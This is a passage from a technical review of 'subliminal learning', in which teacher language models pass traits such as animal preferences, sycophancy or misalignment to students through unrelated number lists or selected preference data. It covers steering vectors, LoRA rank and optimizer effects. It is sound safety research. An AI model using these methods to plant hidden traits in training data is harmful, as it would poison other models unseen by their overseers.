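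Size does not explain which model is the better teacher. In the number experiment with the same data order, the median rise among successful students was 3.6 points when Pythia-410M taught Pythia-160M and 0.9 points when Pythia-160M taught Pythia-410M. When students instead matched the teacher's full token probabilities on ordinary text, Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them.

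Students trained on a teacher's full probabilities can imitate a trait directly, whatever weights they start from. In the experiments with full probabilities, preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and in 13 of these pairings the student acquired a stronger preference than it did from a teacher built on its own base model. The text never mentioned the animal, but the students were trained on the teacher's probability for the animal's name at every position. In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss. Some transfer remained within the same model, but almost none remained from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, so most of the transfer between those two models was direct imitation.

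### Transfer between model families

Other groups found no transfer between unrelated models. Blank and colleagues ran the number experiment in both directions between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The table gives the share of 5,000 replies that named the teacher's animal, with the untrained model's share in brackets.

| Student and source of the numbers | Cat | Dog | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
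| Qwen, numbers from OLMo | 1.2% (2.0%) | 5.2% (10.1%) | 2.6% (8.4%) |
| OLMo, numbers from Qwen | 1.7% (1.5%) | 13.2% (11.9%) | 6.2% (11.3%) |

These results rule out a strong effect but not a weak one. Several shares fell by about half or more, which suggests that training on numbers can itself make a model less likely to name an animal. This decline could hide a small amount of transfer. Comparing the students with controls trained on numbers from an unprompted teacher would reveal it.

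*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) includes such a control in its test of a skill instead of a preference. The teacher had learned to count letters and then answered unrelated instructions. After training on these answers, a student built on a different model, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, counted letters correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%, so the student could learn the skill but did not learn it from the teacher's answers.

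Some of the negative results with number lists may be due to too little data. Feng and colleagues had a cat-prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write a million number lists, about a hundred times the usual amount. They fine-tuned two students on these lists, one from the same Qwen model and one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the LoRA settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.

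Each setting had only one seed, but runs with 200,000 lists and two seeds showed the same gap. Feng and colleagues compared the Llama student with the untrained model, so part of its small rise could come from fine-tuning on any numbers. Training a Llama student on a million lists from an unprompted Qwen would measure that part. Prose can carry preferences between model families more easily than number lists can, but it may also contain hints of the trait that a student with any starting weights can learn.

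Transfer therefore does not require the student and teacher to start from the same weights, although a shared start makes it much stronger in most of these experiments. In small networks with random weights, the hidden layers can start differently, but the heads still have to be compatible. For language models, the most convincing evidence comes from Pythia, with thousands of students and matched controls. Choosing a student from a different model family would greatly reduce the risk of inheriting a preference through number lists, but the preference might still transfer with enough data.

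## Language-model teachers changed only by a prompt

A teacher that differs from the student only in its system prompt starts with the same weights as the student. The teacher displacement D is therefore zero, and the theorem's inequality reduces to 0 ≥ 0. Every imitation step that changes the weights moves the student away from the teacher's weights, yet the student still acquires the trait.

### A weight change in place of the prompt

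Let Δ be the change that the prompt makes to the teacher's imitated outputs. With squared error, the student's first step is η J^T Δ. Suppose some weight change d would produce the same change without the prompt, so that J d = Δ. The step is then η J^T J d, and its inner product with d is η ‖J d‖², as in the original proof. Here d replaces D, and under linearized training the student ends at P d.

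This does not yet explain why the student prefers cats. For that, one small weight change d must reproduce the prompt's effect on both the imitation data and questions about animals. The size of d matters because the student learns only P d, the shortest weight change that matches the imitation data. It misses a part of d with squared length ‖d‖² − ‖P d‖². If matching the animal questions as well adds little to the squared length, the student comes close to matching both.

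Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* treats the number experiment as a special case of context distillation and proves that, in principle, the number lists identify the teacher's prompt. Averaged over the teacher's answers, the loss equals the entropy of those answers plus the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the model's. The divergence is zero with the teacher's own prompt, so no other prompt can fit better. The proof assumes unlimited samples and no filtering.

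To recover the prompt, the experimenters kept the model's weights fixed and trained 128 input vectors in place of the system prompt. They then asked the model to put these vectors into words and searched for the wording that best predicted the number lists. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the teacher's animal.

The method also recovered the animal from lists by Llama models, so those lists contained the preference even though students hardly acquired it through ordinary fine-tuning. Students did acquire it when the experimenters trained only the embedding matrix, which turns each token into a vector, or when they added 16 random tokens or emojis to the student's system prompt during both training and testing. They chose both changes to let a weight update act more like a new system prompt. The results suggest that whether a student acquires the preference depends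 on which weights training can change, as well as on the model and the prompt.

### Prompts as steering vectors

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that experimenters add to a model's activations, the hidden values it computes for each token. Blank and colleagues propose that a trait prompt acts roughly like one steering vector and that the student learns a vector in a similar direction.

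A steering vector would satisfy the missing condition, because adding a constant vector v is equivalent to changing the weights. Part of each layer in a language model ends with a linear map W x + b, and the model adds the result to the token's running representation. Adding v to the bias b therefore adds v to that representation for every token of every input, including number lists and questions about animals. The equivalence is exact whatever the magnitude of v.

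Many language models have no bias at this point, but a change to W can have nearly the same effect. Replacing W with W + v u^T, where u is another fixed vector, adds (u·x) v to the output. This is close to a constant vector if u·x varies little between tokens. The change has rank one, so even the smallest LoRA update can express it.

If a small steering vector v describes the teacher exactly, the theorem applies with v as the displacement. The theorem still doesn't guarantee that the trait transfers, because the student can match the imitated outputs while one entry of its vector moves the wrong way, as in the earlier two-weight example. Number lists constrain the vector in many more directions than the single output in that example.

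Blank and colleagues tested their proposal on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4b-it. Their teacher vector is the average difference in activations between the trait prompt and a neutral prompt, measured on requests for numbers. Their student vector is the average change in activations that fine-tuning produces under the neutral prompt.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the teacher vector while the prompted teacher writes the training data | Almost no transfer |
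| Add the teacher vector, without the prompt, while the teacher writes the data | The student acquires the preference |
| Add the student vector to the untrained model | The model names the animal much more often |
| Undo the trained student's change along the student vector | More than half of the preference disappears |

These interventions show that the vectors affect the trait. But Blank and colleagues chose the layer and usually the strength separately for each test, so the results show what well-chosen vectors can do. The vector also captures only part of the prompt's effect. Adding the teacher vector at the start of the answer lowered the loss on the teacher's number lists from 0.727 to 0.682 per token, which is 32% of the reduction from the full prompt, which lowered it to 0.586. Blank and colleagues do not claim that the vector explains all of the transfer.

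Of 16 animals tested in Qwen, four (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) had teacher vectors that never made the model name the animal, and none of these four preferences transferred. Across all 16, the correlation between steering success and transfer was 0.75. Blank and colleagues conclude that a prompt transfers only if a steering vector approximates it well. But they tested only the average difference in activations, so some other vector might have worked. Tang and colleagues also found a strong correlation between steering and transfer in Pythia, with fine-tuned teachers, but could no longer detect it after accounting for the strength of the teacher's preference.

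Students also learn vectors that have no meaning. When Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors, the cosine between the student's change in activations and the teacher's vector exceeded 0.5 within 1,000 steps. The first-order argument predicts that meaning should not matter, since its proof does not depend on what the displacement does.

This explanation does not apply to the digit experiment, where training only the biases did not work. Changing a bias shifts a neuron's input by the same amount for every image, but learning to tell digits apart requires changes that differ between images. A preference for cats, by contrast, can come from much the same shift on every question.

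### Building the vector into the teacher

In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) gave the teacher a vector instead of a prompt, which avoided the uncertainty about whether a prompt acts like a vector. They trained the vector to make the model give a chosen answer, such as "owl", to questions about its favourite animal. They then added the vector at most of the model's layers while the teacher wrote number lists.

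Across four models and nine animals, steered teachers passed on their preferences more strongly than prompted teachers, which had a clear effect only in Qwen. They also made their students assign more probability to whole phrases, such as "AI is superior to humans", though the probabilities stayed low. Part of their advantage may come from stronger steering, because Morgulis and Hewitt made the steering vector as strong as they could while the teacher still produced valid lists.

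The students' activations shifted along the teacher's vector, mostly at the layers where the teacher had received it. When the experimenters started adding the vector at a later layer, the student's alignment with it also peaked at a later layer. Subtracting the vector from the teacher generally shifted the student the opposite way. In another test, the experimenters froze the model and trained a single vector only to predict the number lists. This vector closely aligned with the teacher's. The first-order argument predicts all of these results for a teacher whose displacement is a constant vector.

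In preliminary tests, Morgulis and Hewitt could not recover a vector from prompted teachers' number lists. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* compares prompted and steered teachers more fully in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Vectors trained on steered teachers' lists transferred the preference more strongly than LoRA did, but vectors trained on prompted teachers' lists did not transfer it reliably. LoRA students of prompted teachers did acquire the preference, but their activations' alignment with the animal's vector did not peak at any layer.

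The missing peak is weak evidence against Blank and colleagues' account, because the experimenters took the animal's vector from requests such as "Tell me about cats" and not from the system prompt. The failure to train a working vector is stronger evidence, but it may reflect where the vector acts. The experimenters trained a vector at one layer and probably applied it to every token, whereas Blank and colleagues, according to the settings they list for their main tests, steered only the tokens before the answer. A prompt could shift those earlier tokens consistently without having a constant effect on the numbers that follow. For now, a single vector describes a steered teacher well but a prompted teacher only incompletely.

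### Log-linearity

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, describe the prompt's effect through probabilities and not activations. Their hypothesis is that the probability of a response r to a request p under a system prompt s approximately satisfies

log P(r | s, p) = φ(s)·ψ(p, r)

Here φ(s) is a list of roughly 10,000 numbers that depends only on the system prompt s, and ψ(p, r) is a list of the same length that depends only on the request p and response r. Let v be φ for the cat prompt minus φ for no prompt. The cat prompt then changes the log-probability of every response by v·ψ(p, r), whether the response concerns numbers or animals.

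In lecture notes on this work, Syla and Li (2026) also assume that fine-tuning mainly changes the model's φ for an empty system prompt and leaves ψ nearly fixed. That φ then takes the place of the weights, and v is the displacement that a prompted teacher otherwise lacks.

The theorem carries over to these new coordinates. The student's first step points along the average ψ of the teacher's answers minus the average ψ of the student's own answers. Its inner product with v is

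KL(teacher, student) + KL(student, teacher)

the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions, which cannot be negative. Log-linearity is therefore a form of the first-order argument that includes the missing condition as a hypothesis about language models. It also has the same weakness, because a step can have a positive inner product with v and still make "cat" less likely.

Syla and Li assume that ψ is roughly the same in different models. If so, a student could acquire the trait without sharing the teacher's starting weights, contrary to explanations that require shared weights. Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this using data that no teacher had written. They started with an existing dataset of response pairs, each with one response marked as preferred, and chose a target prompt, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish. They scored each pair by how much the prompt raised the log-probability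 of the preferred response relative to the other, and kept the highest-scoring pairs. Students trained on these pairs responded in Spanish, although the original dataset contained no Spanish. Such effects also appeared in students from other model families.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* repeated the procedure with a small OLMo model, which selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs. Training on the selected pairs made five different student models more sycophantic or more misaligned than training on random pairs did. These results are good evidence that many weak correlations can add up to a trait. They are weaker evidence about the number experiment, because different models share the meanings of ordinary text, while number lists pass traits between models only weakly.

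### Which numbers carry the signal

Other explanations concern the data. Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, note that a language model has far more tokens than hidden dimensions, so the output weights of unrelated tokens must overlap. They call two tokens entangled if raising the probability of one also raises the other's. In their account, a prompt about owls makes the teacher write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns to write "087" more often also becomes more likely to say "owl".

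In first-order terms, entanglement is a positive entry in the kernel between two outputs. The entanglement account therefore describes one way the first-order argument could operate. The account is narrower because it places the link in the output head, while the kernel also includes every connection through the hidden layers.

In one test without any training, telling Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that it loved the number 23 raised its preference for cats from 1% to 90%. But a prompt passes through the whole network, so this result cannot show that the link lies in the output head. In another test, on GPT-4.1 nano, Zur and colleagues let the teacher write only tokens with a probability above 5%. Transfer of the owl preference fell from 60% to about 28%, so rare tokens seem to matter but cannot be the whole explanation.

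Two later findings show that transfer does not require entangled tokens. According to Blank and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) still found transfer after excluding these tokens from training. Nief and colleagues found that the cat preference transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most probable token, which prevents improbable tokens from appearing. Blank and colleagues add that a student with a cat preference never gives "cat" as its least favourite animal, which is hard to explain if training has only made the word more likely everywhere.

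Schrodi and colleagues trace the signal instead to divergence tokens, the positions in a list where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. According to Nief and colleagues, leaving these positions out of the student's loss eliminated transfer. This too fits the first-order argument, because positions where the prompt doesn't change the teacher's probabilities add only sampling noise to the student's first step. Divergence tokens are where the signal enters the student's training, but they don't explain why it leads to a preference for cats.

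Tang and colleagues asked whether the order and context of the numbers matter. They counted how often each number came first in a teacher's 10,000 lists. They took lists from the original model and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those frequencies. The new lists kept the same requests and lengths, but no number depended on the request or on the numbers before it.

In three versions of Pythia-160M, students trained on these lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer they showed with the teacher's real lists. In four OLMo-1B models, tested with a preference for elephants, students kept 5% to 36%. Because the teachers were fine-tuned base models, D was not zero, and the result may not apply to prompted teachers. In instruction-tuned models, related manipulations such as shuffling the numbers had largely removed transfer.

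The simplest signal a student could copy is a fixed change in number frequencies, which a constant vector added just before the output head could produce. The Pythia result is therefore easy to reconcile with steering vectors. When shuffling removes the effect, the student must depend on how the teacher chooses each number in its context.

### Dependence on the system prompt

Qwen's default system prompt states that the model is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. In the standard number experiment, the student's input includes this prompt in both training and testing. Nief and colleagues varied the system prompt independently at each stage, using a teacher prompted to love wolves. The table gives the share of replies that contain "wolf" for students trained with LoRA at rank 32.

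| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The test prompt seems to affect how often the model mentions wolves, so the fair comparison is within a column. In each column, the student trained with the test prompt has the highest figure. The other two students have similar figures, which suggests that hardly any transfer occurs when the test prompt differs from the training prompt.

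To find out where the preference arises, Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA update on and off at individual tokens. For students trained with the Qwen prompt, keeping the update only at the word "Qwen" preserved most of the effect, while keeping it everywhere else preserved very little. With an empty system prompt, the markers that separate chat turns mattered most instead. The prompt's wording also affected the result. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" in training and testing raised the wolf figure to 74.4%, while a passage of nonsense gave only 10.8%.

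The kernel suggests that this happens because every training example contains the same opening tokens, so a weight change that acts through them can help with every number list at once. A change of the form v u^T does this if u·x is large at the word "Qwen" and small elsewhere. Such a change would give the student a steering vector that the familiar opening activates, rather than a constant one. Consistent with this form, Nief and colleagues found that at LoRA ranks below 64, the largest rank-one component of the updates alone preserved most of the effect.

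Once active, the vector works in other contexts. Nief and colleagues copied activations from the early layers of a trained student into the untrained model, which was running with the ChatGPT prompt. The untrained model then showed the preference for many choices of token position, but not when the position was the last token before the answer.

The student has therefore copied only part of the teacher's function. It reproduces the effect of the wolf prompt on questions it never saw in training, but mainly when they follow the opening it was trained with. Its weight change meets the missing condition mostly in that context. A developer who tests a student under a new system prompt could miss a trait that returns under the old one.

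## Low-rank updates, full fine-tuning and the amount of data

Most of the language-model students described so far trained with LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change. Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that subliminal learning in language models depends on this restriction, and called the effect a LoRA artifact. But in November, Feng and colleagues reported that full fine-tuning also transfers a preference if the student trains on enough different examples.

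### What LoRA changes

LoRA freezes each pretrained weight matrix W0 and adds the product of two smaller matrices:

W = W0 + (α/r) B A

If W0 is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the rank. The number α sets the scale of the update. Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the student is initially identical to the pretrained model. For a 3,584 × 3,584 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 12.8 million weights, LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 57,344, and LoRA at rank 1 adjusts 7,168.

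The restriction affects the very first step. Let G be the gradient of the imitation loss with respect to W, and set α = r. While B is zero, A has no gradient, and a plain gradient step changes B by −η G A^T. W therefore changes by

−η G A^T A

whereas full fine-tuning would change it by −η G. The factor A^T A keeps only the part of the step that acts on r random directions of the layer's input. Over many random choices of A, this factor averages to a multiple of the identity matrix, so on average the step still never points away from the teacher. For one particular A it can.

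Training then also changes A, which lets the student find better directions. Chen, Villar and Hayou calculate that these changes to A matter less as the rank grows. In a high-rank student, training mostly changes B and leaves A close to its random start.

### Rank and learning rate

Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 number lists at ranks from 1 to 512, with a learning rate of 0.0002. The table gives the share of replies that name the teacher's animal.

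| LoRA rank | Cat | Owl | Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.5% | 1.3% | 4.7% |
| 1 | 15.4% | 0.6% | 10.3% |
| 8 | 39.0% | 10.9% | 22.8% |
| 32 | 12.3% | 16.1% | 21.1% |
| 64 | 10.6% | 21.4% | 35.3% |
| 128 | 1.4% | 13.5% | 71.9% |
| 512 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 6.5% |

As the rank increases, transfer rises and then falls for all three animals, peaking at a different rank for each. It disappears under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models.

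A single learning rate cannot suit every rank, however. Nief and colleagues set α = r. For that setting, Chen, Villar and Hayou derive that the best learning rate falls as 1/√r at large ranks, so quadrupling the rank halves it. If the rule also holds for small ranks, rank 1 needs a learning rate 16 times as high as rank 256 does, and a rate that suits the middle of the range leaves rank 1 undertrained.

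Feng and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall in transfer with increasing rank at the shared learning rate. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the rise disappeared, and transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks and fell steadily up to rank 256. With 25,800 lists from a teacher prompted to prefer cats, a rank-1 student named the cat in 87% of its replies and a fully fine-tuned student in 3%. Transfer of preferences for owls, dogs and dolphins also declined as rank increased.

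The learning rate thus explains the weak transfer at low ranks, but not at high ranks. Both groups find that with a few tens of thousands of examples or fewer, transfer weakens as the rank of the update increases, and full fine-tuning produces almost none.

For each rank, Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, excluding rates that made the student incoherent. Taking the best of several noisy runs inflates the result, and many of their comparisons use a single seed, but neither problem could plausibly produce a gap as large as 87% against 3%. Low ranks transferred the preference across a range of learning rates, while rank 256 and full fine-tuning transferred little at any learning rate.

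The choice of learning rate matters more for what a developer should expect, because developers normally pick the rate with the lowest loss on held-out data, not the one that best transmits the teacher's preference for an animal. When Feng and colleagues picked rates this way, transfer still fell with rank for cats and dolphins, but preferences for owls and dogs transferred little at any rank.

Tuning also affects which animal preferences transfer at all. Preferences for frogs and rabbits did not transfer in Blank and colleagues' tests, but Feng and colleagues got strong transfer of both at rank 1 with a higher learning rate. They measured transfer by how often students mentioned the animal in everyday answers, and ran one seed for each animal. Even so, failure at one learning rate is poor evidence that a preference cannot transfer.

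### Why more freedom can weaken transfer

The projection result may explain this. Under linearized training, a fully fine-tuned student recovers only P D, the visible part of the teacher's displacement (or of the weight change that stands in for its prompt). A student that can change more weights has more ways to fit the same examples, and most of them do not include the teacher's change.

In the earlier two-weight case, with D = (3, −1) and one copied output with gradient (1, 1), a student free to change both weights ends at (1, 1) rather than D because one output is too little information to determine both weights. If the student can move only along the line from the start to the teacher, its displacement is c × (3, −1), and c is the only unknown. The copied output rises by 2c and has to rise by 2, so c = 1 and the student recovers D exactly.

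This works because the permitted line contains D. A student that could change only its second weight would end at (0, 2), farther from the teacher than where it started. LoRA isn't aimed at the teacher in advance, but rank 1 allows every rank-one change to a weight matrix, and such a change can act much like a steering vector. If giving a model a love of cats takes little more than a steering vector, a low rank excludes many other ways of fitting the number lists while still allowing the teacher's.

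A student trained on sampled tokens can also fit more of the sampling noise when its weights can move in more directions.

### Unique and repeated examples

If this account is right, more examples should help a student with many free weights, because each new example adds rows to the Jacobian J, which can enlarge the visible part of D. Repeating an example adds no rows, so it can only bring the student closer to an end point that is already fixed.

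Feng and colleagues trained students on 10,000 unique lists for three epochs, 25,800 for two epochs, or 500,000 for one. With 10,000 lists, students with updates of rank 32 or higher barely acquired the cat preference. With 500,000, students at every rank tested acquired it strongly, as did a fully fine-tuned student, and the results differed little between ranks. Full fine-tuning also needed the most data for other animals. A student fully fine-tuned on a million lists named the owl in 86% of replies, and the dog preference appeared under full fine-tuning only with a million lists.

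Larger datasets also require more training steps. At 66 examples per step, the smallest takes about 450 steps and the largest about 7,600. To separate the effect of more data from that of more steps, Feng and colleagues repeated the same 10,000 lists for 40 epochs, or about 6,000 steps. Within a few epochs the students could reproduce their training lists, and they stopped improving on new ones. Their preference for cats kept rising slowly, as expected if they were still moving along directions with small eigenvalues. But after 40 epochs, the high-rank students still had a weaker preference for cats than 25,800 unique lists produced in about 780 steps.

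Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to memorization. A student that memorizes its lists must store more with each new list, while a student that has learned how the teacher writes lists does not. When there are many different lists, learning how the teacher writes them is therefore the simpler solution. Repeating the same lists does not make it simpler, because a student that memorizes has nothing new to store.

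*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* offers some independent support. Its students, built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, trained on 100,000 number lists. Their log-probability of answering with the trait rose by an average of 3.87 at rank 8 (a 48-fold increase in probability) and 3.42 at rank 256 (about 31-fold). Fully fine-tuned cat students also generated cats more often than the original model did. The model and the measure both differ from those in the Qwen2.5 experiments, so the dataset's size may not be the only reason for the flatter curve.

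A stronger signal can make up for fewer examples. When Feng and colleagues gave the teachers a steering vector instead of a prompt, 10,000 lists were enough for equal transfer at every rank from 1 to 256. Fully fine-tuned students also acquired the preference. It was weaker than in LoRA students for owls and cats, and about as strong for dogs. Each of these results comes from one seed. They fit the earlier calculation for sampled tokens, in which a stronger signal requires fewer tokens.

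### Adam and plain gradient descent

The dispute over LoRA overlaps with one over optimizers. Nief and colleagues reported that plain SGD transferred preferences about as well as AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights in a separate step. Blank and colleagues found that their SGD students imitated the teacher well without acquiring its preference, and could not reproduce Nief and colleagues' result with the same settings.

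The amount of unique data explains part of the conflict. Feng and colleagues trained rank-8 students with SGD for about 4,500 steps, and the cat preference transferred from 100,000 unique lists but not from 10,000 lists repeated 30 times. With AdamW, it also transferred from the repeated lists. This accounts for Blank and colleagues' failure with 10,000 lists, but not for Nief and colleagues' success with standard datasets that were just as small.

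Under full fine-tuning, SGD can have an advantage over AdamW. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-160M teachers to prefer dogs or lions and trained each student on 10,000 of its teacher's lists for 20 epochs. They tried LoRA and full fine-tuning, each with both optimizers, over a range of learning rates.

| Student's training | Transfer at the best learning rate |
|---|---|
| LoRA, AdamW | Yes |
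| LoRA, SGD | Yes, at least as strong |
| Full fine-tuning, AdamW | None at any of eight rates |
| Full fine-tuning, SGD | Yes, but weaker than with LoRA |

At one of the eight learning rates, full fine-tuning with AdamW damaged the model's predictions on ordinary text at least as much as SGD did at its best rate, but still transferred nothing. So the lack of transfer was not simply due to the students changing too little.

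The linear theory can explain this contrast only if it treats the two optimizers differently. Plain gradient descent produces P D, the smallest weight change that fits the imitated outputs, but Adam generally does not. Suppose the imitated output has gradient (3, 1) and the teacher has moved by (1, 0), which raises that output by 3. Plain gradient descent moves the student by (0.9, 0.3). If the student instead moves both weights by equal amounts, as Adam does at first, it moves by (0.75, 0.75). Both students match the output exactly, but the first ends 0.32 from the teacher's weights and the second ends 0.79 away.

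In a large network, Adam can fit the examples by slightly changing many weights that have tiny gradients. Full fine-tuning trains the most of these weights and rank 1 the fewest, so rank should matter more with Adam than with SGD. No one has tested this directly, and some evidence counts against it. Blank and colleagues also tried full fine-tuning with SGD in larger models and saw no transfer, though they do not report the learning rate.

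The students in Tang and colleagues' experiment had also changed a great deal. Among those that acquired the preference, loss on ordinary text rose by roughly 1 to 4 nats per token, so the typical probability they gave to the correct next token fell by a factor of between 3 and 55. Changes that large are probably well outside the lazy regime, so the result agrees with linear theory at best qualitatively.

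### Penalties and the shape of the update

If a high-rank student fails because too many solutions fit its data, a penalty that favours small changes might steer it toward the teacher's solution. Feng and colleagues tried this with 10,000 lists. After each AdamW step, an L2 penalty multiplied every entry of A and B by a number slightly below 1. An L1 penalty moved every entry toward zero by a fixed amount and set the smallest to exactly zero.

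They also decomposed each trained update into its singular components, which are rank-one matrices, ordered by size, that add up to the whole update. The effective rank estimates how many components account for most of the update's squared length. The table's last column gives the result of keeping only the largest component of each weight matrix's update.

| Student | Effective rank | Replies naming the cat | Largest component only |
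|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 8, no penalty | 4.3 | 62% | 55% |
| Rank 128, no penalty | 36.6 | 0% | 1% |
| Rank 128, L1 | 21.0 | 80% | 71% |
| Rank 128, L2 | 1.4 | 78% | 72% |
| Rank 256, L1 | 44.8 | 71% | 38% |
| Rank 256, L2 | 1.6 | 79% | 82% |

The decomposition covers only one student per row, but the preference transferred to the penalized students in three seeds at both ranks. Feng and colleagues tuned both the learning rates and the strength of each penalty for the best result.

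The L2 penalty turned high-rank updates into nearly rank-one updates because penalising the factors B and A acts as a penalty on the sum of the singular values of their product B A. For a given product, this sum equals the smallest possible value of half the summed squares of the entries of A and B. An update with one singular value of 1 and an update with a hundred singular values of 0.1 have the same squared length, but their singular values sum to 1 and 10. The penalty therefore strongly favours the first update, which has the rank-one form a steering vector needs.

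An L2 penalty on the full weight change does not favor low-rank changes, because it depends only on squared length. This may be why penalties helped little with full fine-tuning in phantom transfer, where the teacher answers ordinary instructions in prose. When the teacher's trait was a preference for Catholicism, the best L2 penalty raised transfer at rank 256 to about the level at rank 8. Under full fine-tuning, the share of replies naming Catholicism rose only from 14% to 21%, and the effective rank stayed above 1,000.

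Under plain linearized training, penalties should not help this much, because a penalty on size would only shrink P D. The benefit must come from something the linear account leaves out, such as Adam's insensitivity to the size of the change, the product form of LoRA, or noise in the sampled tokens.

Penalties on a model's outputs have had mixed effects. Liminal training, which penalizes divergence from the base model's outputs, reduced transfer from number lists. Feng and colleagues trained students on preference pairs selected from existing data using a prompt about owls. Raising the weight of a similar penalty from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the students' owl preference at every rank and under full fine-tuning, although a weight of 0.64 reversed some or all of the gain.

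Transfer does not require a nearly rank-one update. With 250,000 lists, a rank-32 student named the owl in 98% of replies with its whole update and 96% with only the update's largest component. At rank 256, the figures were 96% and 28%. The fully fine-tuned student, trained on a million lists, had an update with an effective rank of about 1,900. It named the owl in 86% of replies with the whole update, 19% with the eight largest components and 2% with only the largest.

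When Feng and colleagues enlarged those eight components to the length of the whole update, the figure returned to 86%. The leading directions can therefore produce the full preference by themselves. But this took a nearly sixfold enlargement, because they held only about 3% of the update's squared length. At the size the student had learned them, they produced the full preference only in combination with many smaller components.

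### The digit experiment by rank

A preference for one animal may be an unusually simple trait. Classifying digits is more complex, and Feng and colleagues used the digit experiment to test whether the best rank is also higher. They froze the student's biases, trained a LoRA update on every layer for 600 steps, and varied the number of noise images. For each setting they tuned the learning rate and ran eight teacher-student pairs.

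With enough noise images, accuracy rose up to about rank 16 and then levelled off. Rank 1, the best rank for a cat preference, was among the worst here. Up to rank 16, the student was about as accurate as the teacher would be if its weight change were reduced to the same rank, so the limit seems to be what a low-rank update can express. Higher ranks and full fine-tuning needed more noise images to do equally well, which matches the results with number lists.

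Feng and colleagues then restricted the teacher's update to a chosen rank. As the student's rank increased, its accuracy stopped improving at about the teacher's rank. With a rank-1 teacher, accuracy was level across low student ranks, fell at high ones, and was lowest under full fine-tuning, much as it was for animal preferences. This is the more convincing test because it varied only the complexity of the teacher's update and kept the task and network the same.

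Some of the decline at high ranks came from too little training, though. With 60,000 noise images, training for five times as many steps partly closed the gap. Insufficient training and insufficient data can produce similar results when ranks are compared at a fixed number of steps, so separating them requires both longer runs and larger datasets. Full fine-tuning also transferred the least in language models, in a less controlled version of the test that used a letter-counting skill and a conditional switch of language.

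## Which traits leak

Under linearized training, the student's change in a trait is g·(P D), where g is the trait's gradient and P D is the visible part of the teacher's displacement. A trait should therefore leak if it accounts for much of the displacement, if that part of the displacement affects the imitated outputs, and if the student's weights can make the same change.

The trait's share of the displacement matters mainly because training data is noisy and limited. The trait's meaning should not matter, so a love of owls and a habit of cheating should leak about equally well if they need weight changes of similar size and shape.

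### Preferences

Preferences for some animals are much harder to pass on than others, though all should be easy because something close to a steering vector can produce them. Cloud and colleagues found that preferences for kangaroos and leopards do not transfer in Qwen2.5-7B. When Feng and colleagues trained rank-1 students with tuned learning rates, the kangaroo preference transferred in both seeds. Like the preferences for frogs and rabbits, it needed a higher learning rate than the cat preference, and it appeared only within a narrow range of rates. The leopard preference still did not transfer reliably.

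Blank and colleagues attribute such failures to the model's weak representation of some animals. But rabbits and frogs had also failed their steering test, so a failed test does not rule out transfer under other training settings. Steering worked well for peacocks, but the preference had not transferred after two epochs. After ten, it was about as strong in the student as under steering. A weight change along directions with small eigenvalues would show the same delay.

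The training data also affects which preferences transfer. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer of animal preferences in eight new fine-tuning tasks. In a summarization task, the whale preference transferred almost completely and the giraffe preference not at all. In a task with sequences of names, all nine preferences tested transferred strongly. A trait that barely transfers through one kind of output may therefore still transfer easily through another.

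Students also acquire traits close to the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* measured how training for each of 30 traits affected the others, and found clusters of related traits that recurred across models and types of data. The effect of training on the target trait itself varied much more. The first-order theory predicts such clusters, because traits with similar gradients shift together. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, the log-probability of "hawk" rose more than that of "eagle" in students of eagle-loving teachers, and "scarlet" rose more than "crimson" in students of crimson-loving ones.

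The same experimenters tested whether students acquire the teacher's attitude to a subject or only the subject itself. They prompted some teachers to hate cats and others to love them. Students of the cat-hating teachers named cats as an animal they love in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of the cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. Both prompts told the teacher to think about the subject all the time, so they may have produced largely the same displacement. The attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it.

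### Learned skills

A skill that takes thousands of examples to learn is a harder test. *Beyond Owls* created one by generating a small neural network with random weights and training a teacher, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to predict the network's four outputs from its four inputs. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn this. It then continued lists of words and answered ordinary instructions, and a filter removed all digits and any words connected with the task.

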